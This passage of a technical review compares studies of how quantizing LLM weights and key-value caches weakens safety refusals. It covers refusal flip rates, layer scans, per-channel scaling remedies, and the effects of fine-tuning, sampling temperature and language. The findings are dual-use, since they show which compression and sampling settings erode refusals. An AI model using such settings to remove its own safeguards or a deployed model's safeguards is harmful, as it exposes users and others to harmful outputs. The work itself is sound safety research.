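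The weights stayed at 16 bits. In every layer, the software rounded the keys and values, then converted them back before attention used them. In the main tests, each token had its own scale and offset. WildGuard, a language model trained as a classifier, labelled each reply as refusal or compliance. It agreed with human annotators on 94% of 200 sampled replies.

The main measure is the percentage of the requests refused at 16 bits that the model complies with after rounding. It excludes requests that change from compliance to refusal. The table gives the results on AdvBench.

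| Model | Refusal rate, 16 bits | Refusal rate, 4 bits | Refusals flipped, 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 3.70 → 4.08 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.30 → 5.45 |
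| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 5.54 → 6.60 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 → 7.50 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 93.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 4.59 → 4.73 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 7.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 → 4.09 |
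| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 10.02 → 10.25 |

The number of bits at which models start to lose refusals varies. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 28% of its refusals on the team's own harmful requests at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B kept almost all of its AdvBench refusals at 3 bits and lost 92% of them at 2 bits. But at 4 bits, ten of the eleven models had AdvBench refusal rates within four percentage points of their original rates.

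### Flips that cancel

Mistral-7B is the study's main example of a silent failure, because it lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%. That 15.2% is the 50 requests, out of 328 refused at 16 bits, that the model complied with at 4 bits. Another 44 requests changed from compliance to refusal, so total refusals fell only from 328 to 322 of the 520 requests. If rounding had erased a refusal signal, most of the changes should have been from refusal to compliance.

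Narrow margins explain this pattern better. Mistral and Mixtral had the lowest refusal rates to begin with, so many requests were probably close to their boundary between refusing and complying. The HarmBench results also support this explanation. Every model refused HarmBench requests less often than AdvBench requests, and in ten of the eleven models a 4-bit cache flipped a larger share of the HarmBench refusals. The share rose from 0.8% on AdvBench to 5.3% on HarmBench for LLaMA, and from 3.7% to 13.3% for DeepSeek. The models and the rounding method were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts. However, Xu and colleagues did not record margins, so this evidence is indirect.

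Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a loss that is easy to miss. Its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6% on AdvBench and from 44.1% to 33.4% on HarmBench, while perplexity rose by 26%. An operator might notice a rise of that size but would not infer from it that the model had stopped refusing about a sixth of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

Some models refused more often after rounding. At 3 bits, LLaMA's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, and Mistral-Small's from 63.4% to 78.1%. Part of the increase may come from mislabelling, because WildGuard can count garbled text as a refusal.

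### A model that breaks altogether

With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost its refusals, but it also lost most of its other abilities. It complied with 90% of the AdvBench requests it had refused before quantization, yet WildGuard labelled 97.2% of its replies to XSTest's safe prompts as refusals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With a perplexity of 44,985, it could hardly predict ordinary text, so many of the "compliant" replies may not have contained usable help.

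Qwen's instruction following failed before its refusals did. With an 8-bit cache, it stopped refusing 0.2% of the AdvBench prompts it had previously refused, but failed 23% of the IFEval prompts it had previously passed. At 6 bits, its IFEval pass rate was 16.8%, down from 69.5%. These results count against the theory that refusal is far more fragile than the rest of the model's behaviour.

All the evidence from real serving software comes from the same model. Xu and colleagues ran it in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests, and it refused 99 with a 16-bit cache. Storing the cache in the FP8 format E4M3 flipped seven of those refusals. The E5M2 format, which covers a wider range but has one less bit of precision, flipped 30. With so few prompts, the 95% intervals for the flip rate are wide, from 3.5% to 13.9% for E4M3 and from 22% to 40% for E5M2.

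In a shorter version of the study, Xu and colleagues describe the E5M2 result as about 150 times worse than simulated 8-bit rounding. That ratio is very imprecise because it divides 30.3% by a rate based on a single flip in 515 refusals. They also call cache quantization a production default, although vLLM's "auto" setting keeps the cache in the model's own data type. The FP8 result is a warning to operators who have turned on cache quantization for this model, but it does not measure the rate for other models.

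### The layer scan and three failure modes

To find where the damage arises, the researchers rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the others at 16. They used a single symmetric scale for the whole tensor, which is harsher than the per-token scales of the main tests.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer's cache flipped 82.9% of AdvBench refusals. Rounding only the last layer's flipped 56.3%, but none when each token had its own scale. No other layer's rounding flipped more than 2%. In Mistral-7B, rounding flipped more than 10% of refusals in 11 of the 32 layers when each was rounded alone, but never more than 22.3%. With the whole cache at 4 bits, all 465 of Qwen's flipped replies differed from the original at the first token, while Mistral's typically first differed at about the sixth.

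The researchers then took each model's most sensitive layer and rounded it again with a separate scale for every channel. They call the improvement per-channel reduction, or PCR:

$$\mathrm{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{flip rate with one scale per channel}}{\text{flip rate with one scale per tensor}}$$

Using separate scales in Qwen's first layer reduced the flip rate on Xu and colleagues' own prompts from 68.8% to 31.2%, a PCR of 54.5%. They use PCR and the number of sensitive layers to sort models into three failure modes.

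| Failure mode | Proposed cause | PCR | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier crushes safety | Refusal depends on ordinary channels, and outliers make their step too coarse | Above 70% | One scale for every 64 channels |
| Outlier as safety | Refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so separate scales help little | Below 30% | Keep the critical layers at 16 bits |
| Multi-layer dilution | Many layers each contribute some damage | Any | Combine the two remedies or use more bits |

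All eleven models had a PCR of at least 50%, so the study contains no clear case of the second mode. Xu and colleagues still use that mode to explain Qwen, where they describe a partial overlap between refusal channels and outliers.

That explanation conflicts with the channel-range formula, by which a channel as wide as the widest one already has nearly the best step it could get. Xu and colleagues call such channels well resolved when they introduce the second mode, but in their conclusion they write that shared scales "crush" them. If refusal in Qwen depended on well-resolved channels, it should have survived longer than in other models, but it failed first.

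### Which channels do the damage

The study also rounded selected groups of channels and left the rest of the layer at 16 bits. The table shows the share of AdvBench refusals that flipped.

| Channels rounded to 3 bits | Qwen-2.5-7B, first layer | Mistral-7B, fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| All, with one scale | 82.9% | 22.3% |
| All, with a scale for each channel | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Largest 5% (outliers) | 16.1% | 6.1% |
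| The other 95% | 75.1% | 15.2% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Smallest 50% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Random 50% | 49.3% | 10.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that which channels are rounded matters, not only how many. Comparisons between groups of equal size support this. In Qwen, rounding the largest 5% of channels did more harm than rounding a random 5%, and rounding a random half did far more harm than rounding the smallest half. Mistral's results point the same way, but less clearly. Xu and colleagues instead base their conclusion on a comparison of the non-outlier channels with a random 5%, which is unfair because the first group is 19 times as large as the second.

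Larger channels therefore mattered more, channel for channel. Most of the damage in Qwen came from the 95% of channels that are not outliers, but rounding only the weakest half caused none. If the rounding step was set from the whole tensor, those weak channels mostly rounded to zero and the model still refused. If it was set from the weak half alone, the step was small and the test was mild. Either way, the result does not support the idea that refusal depends on the weakest channels.

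Both models also cross the diagnostic's boundary on AdvBench. Qwen's PCR is 74%, which puts it among the models whose ordinary channels lose precision because of outliers. Mistral's falls from 76.9% on the smaller set to about 70%, or 64.4% in another of the study's calculations.

To link the rounding error to refusal more directly, Xu and colleagues estimated a refusal direction in each of these two models and measured how much of the error lay along it. The amount was 8.2 times larger in Qwen than in Mistral, mostly because Qwen's total error was 4.5 times larger. The share of the error along the refusal direction was 5.7% in Qwen and 3.1% in Mistral. It is unclear what this projection measures, because the direction comes from the residual stream and the error from the cached vectors, which have fewer channels in these models. The experiment also did not measure α, the relative energy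 of the refusal signal, so its value is still only inferred.

### Why Qwen's first layer fails

In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token and its position, because attention has not yet added information from the rest of the prompt. The key therefore cannot encode whether the whole request is harmful. Damage to these keys affects refusal by disrupting how the model processes any text, which fits the sharp worsening in perplexity and instruction-following.

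Research on reasoning models suggests a simpler cause. Qwen models of this generation add a fixed bias to every key. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that very large biases create extreme outlier channels in the key cache of two small reasoning models derived from Qwen. Methods with one scale per token, including QuaRot, did badly, while methods with one scale per channel did better. Another remedy is to round the keys before the model adds the bias.

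*Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) traced the problem to the layer that Xu and colleagues had identified. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias accounts for almost all of the average key in the first layer. With FP8 keys, the error in the worst head's attention scores was at least as large as the signal. The version of the model without instruction tuning, which has not had the later training that teaches refusal, also collapsed, so the collapse does not depend on how that training encoded refusal.

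The bias does not fully explain the collapse, because Qwen2.5-72B has the same bias-dominated first layer and kept 99.8% of its AdvBench refusals with a 4-bit cache. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* concludes that the bias explains where the average key comes from but does not predict which models will collapse. The paper also tried to predict collapse from the size of the average key, but the rule failed on the next model tested, Qwen3-8B.

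These findings also weaken a claim that Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou make in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, another version of the study, that the post-training recipe rather than the architecture determines how concentrated refusal is in a model. Testing that claim requires models with the same pretrained base and different post-training, and their eleven models include no such pair.

### Keys and values

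Rounding only the keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals, while rounding only the values flipped 0.6%. Across the models, the squared error from rounding was 4 to 87 times as large in the keys as in the values. Errors in the keys also change which tokens the model attends to, while errors in the values partly average out across tokens.

Xu and colleagues report that rounding the keys alone accounts for 76% to 102% of the refusals flipped by a 4-bit cache in eight of the nine models they tested. The exception was Phi-3.5-mini, where rounding the values flipped slightly more refusals than rounding the keys. Three of the eight had four or fewer flips, too few for a percentage to mean much. The shares for keys and values also overlap. In Mistral-7B, rounding the keys alone flipped 38 refusals, the values alone 29, and both together 50. Keeping the keys at 16 bits would therefore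 protect Qwen well but Mistral only partly.

At 3 bits, LLaMA lost 18 refusals when only the keys were rounded, but only eight when the values were rounded as well. In a set of 16 requests that lost their refusals only with the keys alone rounded, the replies averaged 1,137 characters and read as fluent text, compared with 76 mostly garbled characters when both were rounded. WildGuard counted the garbled replies as refusals, so more damage to the model can look like better safety.

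### Finer scales, KIVI and rotation

Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced flips in most models. On AdvBench, Mistral-7B's flip rate at 4 bits fell from 15.2% to 7.3%, DeepSeek's at 3 bits from 51.6% to 7.6%, and Gemma's at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. In OLMo-2-7B, which the researchers held out as a final test, 58% of refusals on 200 AdvBench requests flipped with one scale per tensor, and none did with groups of 64.

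Qwen-2.5-7B barely improved, with 88.2% of refusals still flipping at 4 bits. Keeping its first layer at 16 bits cut the rate to 5.4%, and keeping the first two cut it to 1.9%. The rate fell to 0.6% with three layers but rose to 5.8% with four.

At 2 bits, the researchers also tried KIVI, which uses a separate scale for each key channel, and a Hadamard rotation within each attention head, similar to QuaRot's. The table orders the models by PCR.

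| Model | PCR | Plain 2-bit cache | KIVI | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 85.3% | 66.4% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 80.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 1.2% | not tested |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 17.6% | 42.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | 98.0% | 46.0% | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 80.2% | 62.1% | 92.4% |
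| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 83.1% | 47.5% | not tested |

At 2 bits, rotation raised Qwen's flip rate from 80% to 92%. Xu and colleagues argue that it diluted the outlier channels that carry refusal in this model. But at 4 bits, rotation lowered the flip rate from 90.3% to 78.6%, which would not be expected from dilution. Qwen's perplexity at 2 bits was also above 50,000 even without rotation, so the 2-bit comparison is between two broken models. The large key bias is a simpler explanation for both results. It also accounts for KIVI's results at 4 bits, where separate key scales reduced Qwen's flips from 90.3% to 13.8%.

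A plain 2-bit cache raised perplexity about tenfold or more in every model. The 2-bit recoveries therefore show that finer scales can restore a model's overall function, but they don't show a repair specific to refusal.

Telling the model at the start of the conversation to refuse illegal or harmful requests also cut Mistral's flips at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, and DeepSeek's at 3 bits from 51.6% to 11.1%. Stronger instructions plausibly widen the margin of each refusal, so the same noise flips fewer refusals. But at 2 bits, the instruction made four of the nine models worse, including Qwen and LLaMA.

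### Where the diagnostic misses

Xu and colleagues say that PCR predicted the direction of KIVI's effect in all eight models. KIVI never increased the flip rate, so guessing that finer scales always help would have been equally accurate. PCR was less useful for predicting the size of the benefit. Across the table, its rank correlation with the share of flips that KIVI removed is only about 0.14, and DeepSeek had the second-highest PCR of the eight models but the smallest proportional gain.

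LLaMA is the other model for which the prediction was clearly wrong. Its PCR of 70% suggested that groups of 64 would help, but they raised the flip rate by 46% in the 3-bit tests on the team's own prompts. The researchers attribute this to damage spread over many layers. Yet only three of LLaMA's 32 layers had flipped more than 10% of refusals in the scan, and none had reached the 20% that their own rule requires. Yi-1.5-9B shows how much the number of layers above 10% depends on the prompts. On the team's set, where four flips were enough to pass 10%, 33 of its 48 layers did so, but no layer passed 6% on AdvBench.

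The protocol estimates PCR from 20 prompts by default, which is often too few. When the researchers repeatedly drew sets of 20 prompts from AdvBench, Mistral's PCR ranged from 0% to 100%. In 96% of Gemma's sets nothing flipped, so PCR was undefined. The researchers recommend using more prompts when the estimate is this uncertain.

The stated memory overheads are also too low. Keeping two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits supposedly adds 7% to the cache, but 7% is the share of layers kept at 16 bits. Those layers use 16 bits per number instead of 4, so the cache grows by 21%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the recommended fix keeps 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3, an average of 9.1 bits per number. It still flips 6.9% of refusals, whereas a plain 8-bit cache is smaller and flips 0.6%.

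### Other studies of cache compression and safety

No independent group appears to have repeated the refusal tests with a rounded cache. The closest studies use eviction, which removes whole tokens from the cache. Rounding makes every entry slightly wrong, while eviction deletes some entries and leaves the rest exact, so results from one can't confirm results from the other.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that evicting tokens from the cache weakened some system prompt instructions much faster than others. Instructions to keep the prompt secret degraded soonest, but they held up better at the same cache size when their tokens were forcibly retained. *AnchorKV* (2026) protects refusal in a similar way when choosing which tokens to drop. It also describes earlier work on jailbreaks, in which the words of the harmful request tended to receive the least attention. Eviction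 could therefore delete the request and make the attack fail.

The choice of refusal test also affects the results here. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) examines softer refusals under cache compression. A search for stock phrases can miss these refusals even though a classifier still recognises them, so counting keywords would make a change in wording look like a loss of safety.

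## Refusal in models with quantized weights

Several groups have tested whether models with quantized weights still refuse harmful requests, and their results range from a severe drop in refusals to no drop.

Kadadekar reports the most alarming results, with nine of the 51 builds keeping their quality but refusing far less often. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found little general harm from quantization. They collected about 322,000 replies from nine models at three precisions and six sampling temperatures. In seven of the nine models, 4-bit AWQ did not raise the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply).

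*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safest method depends on the model, while *Q-resafe* reports safety losses with every method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compares results in English with those in Korean and Arabic. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether models detect danger internally.

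| Study | Models | Methods | Prompts | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, with 1 to 8 billion parameters | GGUF from 8 to 2 bits, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ | 220 harmful requests and jailbreaks per build | Stock phrases and model judges | Refusals down 12–68 points in nine builds with stable quality |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | 8-bit GPTQ, 4-bit AWQ | About 2,000 replies per setting | Six safety models | Attack success level or lower at 4 bits in seven models |
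| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | AWQ, QUIK, QUIP# and AQLM at 4 or 2 bits | XSafety and 1,067 questions selected from it | Gemma 2 27B and five linguists | Best 4-bit method for Llama is the worst for Mistral |
| *Q-resafe* | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | AWQ, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA at 8 and 4 bits | AdvBench | Attack success rate | Llama's rate rises from 0.3% to 17–42% at 4 bits, even with harmless tuning data |
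| Al Hakim and colleagues | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | FP8, LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant, GPTQ, AWQ | MultiJail in three languages, and English sets | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and trained classifiers | Larger 4-bit losses in Korean and Arabic than in English |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Six, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters | LLM.int8(), 4-bit NormalFloat | 313 StrongREJECT requests | StrongREJECT's trained grader | Harmful replies level or lower at 4 bits in all six |

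### Stock phrases and model judges

Kadadekar measured the drops in refusal of 12 to 68 points by searching the replies for about 15 stock refusal phrases, and also had language models judge the replies. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which appears to describe the same data, gives both measures for seven of the nine builds.

| Build | Change in quality (BERTScore, points) | Refusals by stock phrases | Refusals by model judge |
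|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | 93.6% → 31.8% | 100% → 62.6% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | 76.4% → 55.5% | 100% → 78.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | 93.6% → 80.0% | 100% → 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | 93.2% → 80.9% | 99.8% → 96.1% |

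The judges confirm a loss of 22 to 44 points in five of the AWQ and GPTQ builds, but of less than four points in the two GGUF builds. The other two of the nine builds are AWQ and GPTQ versions of Mistral-7B, for which the phrase search is least reliable. The search finds refusals in 24% of the baseline's replies, while the judge finds them in 91%.

The two measures also give different results for the 2-bit GGUF build of Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate fell from 94% to 37% when measured by stock phrases, but only from 100% to 98% when measured by the judge.

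The judged figures for Llama may not be comparable across builds, because Qwen2.5-7B seems to have judged the baselines, while Gemma 3 12B judged the AWQ and GPTQ builds. But Gemma judged every build of Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their AWQ and GPTQ builds still lost 16 to 30 points, so a change of judge does not explain the whole loss.

As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies, and its labels matched the main judge's on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change the classification of any flagged build. This result is hard to interpret for the two GGUF builds because their judged losses were already below the 10-point threshold for flagging a build.

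*Conclusive Report 134-137*, a synthesis by the same project, found almost no agreement beyond chance between automated classifiers and model judges on AdvBench (a kappa of 0.013, where 1 is perfect agreement). When nearly every reply is a refusal, kappa can be low even if the two methods usually agree. Still, a kappa this low is a poor basis for comparing refusal rates from different studies.

Broken replies also make results harder to interpret, because they can look like extreme caution or total compliance depending on the scoring. In the KV cache tests, some of them counted as refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues found that SmoothQuant made Gemma-7B produce only invalid or irrelevant replies, yet they list an attack success rate of 100% for this build on two benchmarks. They excluded the build from later analysis.

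### Different software for the baseline

Quality scores rose in two of Kadadekar's worst builds, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-1B. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text, rose by more than 8 points in both. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, rose by 26 and 27 points. Banterhearts suggests that the builds scored higher because they answered harmful requests at length instead of refusing briefly. But the harmful requests were in a separate test, and the quality test consisted of summaries, questions, programming and similar tasks.

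A software mismatch is a more plausible cause than rounding, which is unlikely to improve a model this much by itself. The baselines and GGUF builds ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. According to Banterhearts, every format received the same prompt templates, but Ollama normally adds a model's chat format automatically, whereas Transformers generally adds it only when the researcher's code applies it. Without that format, even a 16-bit model may refuse less often.

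In the GPTQ build of Phi-2, the most common opening of a reply changed from an apology to the start of a numbered answer. A different prompt format could explain this change as easily as damage from rounding.

The software cannot explain all the differences in refusal rates. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B both ran in Transformers, but the AWQ build refused 60% of the requests and the GPTQ build 36%, counting refusals by stock phrases. Kadadekar used 16-bit models from Hugging Face for internal probes but took the refusal baselines from Ollama. To separate the effects of software and rounding, researchers would need to measure the 16-bit models' refusals in Transformers too.

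The GGUF comparisons avoid this problem because the baseline and the quantized builds ran in the same software. Q4_K_M, the usual default on desktop computers, changed judged refusals by less than three points in all six models. The largest change was about 8 points with Q3_K_S and 16 points with Q2_K. The GGUF figures are more relevant than the AWQ and GPTQ losses to someone running a default desktop build.

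Other audits also give reason to doubt that AWQ and GPTQ generally destroy refusal. In the Banterhearts data, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, fell by 14 points with AWQ and 19 with GPTQ. When Al Hakim and colleagues tested the same model on harmful requests in English, its share of safe replies rose by 0.6 points with AWQ and fell by 0.1 with GPTQ. The two tests used different software, prompts and scoring, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap the software caused.

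### Model size, initial safety and quantizer

SmolLM3-3B was the clearest failure in Prasad and Pal's audit. Quantizing it to 4 bits raised the attack success rate from 18.5% to 36.0%. It was also the least safe of the nine models before quantization, so many of its refusals may have had narrow margins.

However, quantization does not always weaken refusal in models that are small or already refuse poorly at 16 bits. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B, which is smaller than SmolLM3-3B, gave harmful replies to 20.4% of requests at 16 bits and 18.8% at 4 bits.

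The choice of quantizer also affects how often a model replies safely, but the ranking of quantizers differs between models. Kharinaev and colleagues compared AWQ with QUIK, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision, and with two methods that round several weights together, QUIP# and AQLM. QUIP# also rotates the weights before rounding them. The table gives the percentage of safe replies on their set of 1,067 questions.

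| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AQLM at 2 bits kept Llama almost as safe as AWQ did at 4 bits. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't predict a quantized model's safety, and testing a method on one model doesn't show that it is safe for another.

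These scores are fairly trustworthy, because the judge model's ratings matched those of human assessors on 92% of replies. The human ratings also show that a quantized model can become both less safe and less capable. With 2-bit QUIP#, the share of Llama's replies that the linguists rated unsafe rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and the share with errors such as gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

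### Fine-tuning and random sampling

*Q-resafe* reports a greater loss of safety than the milder audits, possibly because three of its four methods fine-tune the model as part of quantization. After training on ten harmless conversations, the 4-bit versions of Llama-2 had attack success rates of 16.9% to 42.3%, compared with 0.3% for the original. With ten examples chosen to encourage harmful or unquestioning replies, the rates were 71% to 85%.

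Rounding probably caused little of this damage. With harmless data, using 8 bits instead of 4 lowered Llama's attack success rate by less than two percentage points for each of the three methods. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause, since even a little further training can weaken refusals in a full-precision model. GPTQ and AWQ, by contrast, use their calibration texts only to guide the rounding.

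For AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, *Q-resafe* changed the sampling settings to make refusals easier to break. The 4-bit Llama-2 model then had an attack success rate of 42.4%. The rate before quantization was apparently 29.8% under the same settings, so sampling accounted for most of the rise from 0.3% to 42.4%. Prasad and Pal's AWQ results need not conflict with this one, because they report the effects of quantization and temperature separately.

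Sampling can also change whether a model refuses a given prompt, even without any rounding. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds and temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

The average can hide this instability. Across the four models in that study, the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, although incoherent replies may partly explain this. Prasad and Pal likewise found that vulnerable models' decisions became much less stable at high temperatures, even when average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically amplify each other's effects.

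### Prompts and languages

AdvBench requests are blunt, and many models refuse nearly all of them before quantization. They are good for detecting a collapse in refusals but may miss a smaller loss of margin. Kharinaev and colleagues selected their 1,067 questions from the larger XSafety set to make a more demanding test. At 4 bits, AWQ reduced Llama's share of safe replies by 0.6 points on the full set and 3.6 points on the selected questions. For Mistral with QUIP#, the losses were 1.3 and 5.3 points.

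Multiple-choice safety tests measure knowledge of safety rather than refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction removed. It averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench, one such test, the same as the ordinary model, although far more of its written replies were unsafe.

Quantization can make a model much worse at picking safe answers on a multiple-choice test while barely changing how often it refuses harmful requests. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7%, while attack success on two English sets of harmful requests rose by only 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points. A model can also pick the safe answers on such a test but fail to refuse harmful requests.

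The language of the request makes a clearer difference. The next table shows how 4-bit rounding changed the share of safe replies on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | −4.6 points | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
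| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |

English fared best in every row. The difference is even larger when the losses are measured relative to each language's 16-bit result. At 16 bits, Llama gave safe replies to 83% of the English requests, 32% of the Arabic ones and 15% of the Korean ones. GPTQ removed about 5% of the safe replies in English and more than half in Arabic and Korean.

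Al Hakim and colleagues put invalid replies in a separate category, so some of these lost replies may have become nonsense rather than harmful advice. Llama's GPTQ build also lost accuracy on SafetyBench, which suggests more general damage. But its AWQ build kept nearly all of its SafetyBench accuracy and showed the same pattern across languages.

Limited safety training in Korean and Arabic could leave refusals with narrower margins. Calibration texts may also represent these languages poorly, which would affect GPTQ and AWQ more than methods without calibration. The study measured neither margins nor the effect of different calibration texts, so its results do not distinguish between these explanations.

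### Recognition of danger inside the model

A model could stop refusing because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and complies anyway. Prosvirnin and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by examining the model just before it began to reply. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words each layer makes available for later output.

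The researchers counted how many of the 100 strongest candidate words in each layer were related to danger or refusal. From the totals, they calculated the probability that a random harmful request would score higher than a random harmless one with alarming wording. A value of 0.5 means the model shows no sign of telling the two kinds of request apart.

At 16 bits, four of the six models scored about 0.97 or higher, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.895, and a Qwen model whose refusal direction had been removed scored 0.593. Rounding to 8 bits changed no model's score by more than about 0.01. Rounding to 4 bits changed the top four scores by less than 0.01, but it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 0.041 and raised the edited model's by 0.086. The edited model's harmful replies also fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. The researchers suggest that rounding partly erased the edit, much as it can undo the small weight changes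 made by unlearning.

In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, 4-bit rounding also shifted words related to compliance towards harmful requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models, but none of the three gave more harmful replies at 4 bits. The shift might mean that the models refused by narrower margins, but that these prompts were too easy to reveal it. It might also mean that the models worded their refusals differently, because polite refusals contain some of the same words.

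The experiment therefore shows little loss of danger recognition in these models, but none of them lost many refusals. The same method would be more informative on a build that had lost many. Kadadekar's probes of refusal directions and neurons included such builds but could not reliably distinguish them from the others.

### Behaviours these benchmarks do not trigger

A model should refuse nearly every prompt in a harmful-prompt benchmark, so these benchmarks test refusal efficiently. But they provide little evidence about other behaviours that arise only once in many thousands of uses.

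Suppose a behaviour is needed in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 conversations, the number of replies Prasad and Pal had per setting, would have an 82% chance of containing no example. Even if the sample contained one and the quantized model failed on it, the average score would barely change. Testing such a behaviour requires prompts written to trigger it, as AdvBench's prompts are written to trigger refusal.

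Refusal may also be a poor stand-in for other rarely used behaviours, because developers train it directly with many examples. A behaviour that is rare in both training and use could have narrower margins. The Korean and Arabic results are the closest evidence in these audits. They suggest that models are more vulnerable where they have had less safety training, but they only concern refusal of openly harmful requests.

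## Whether the size or the pattern of the error moves refusal

Audits of quantized weights have produced conflicting results, sometimes for the same model at the same number of bits. One possible reason is that refusal reacts to any disturbance of the weights, so every error of a given size shifts it in the same direction. Another is that the exact pattern of the rounding error matters, so refusal can shift in opposite directions in two 4-bit builds of one model. Kaya (2026) tested both explanations in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* by comparing 4-bit rounding with artificial errors of the same size.

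The study uses Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with greedy decoding. Its main 4-bit builds use plain rounding with one scale for every 64 weights. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting their data, but kept the plan in a private code repository, not a public registry.

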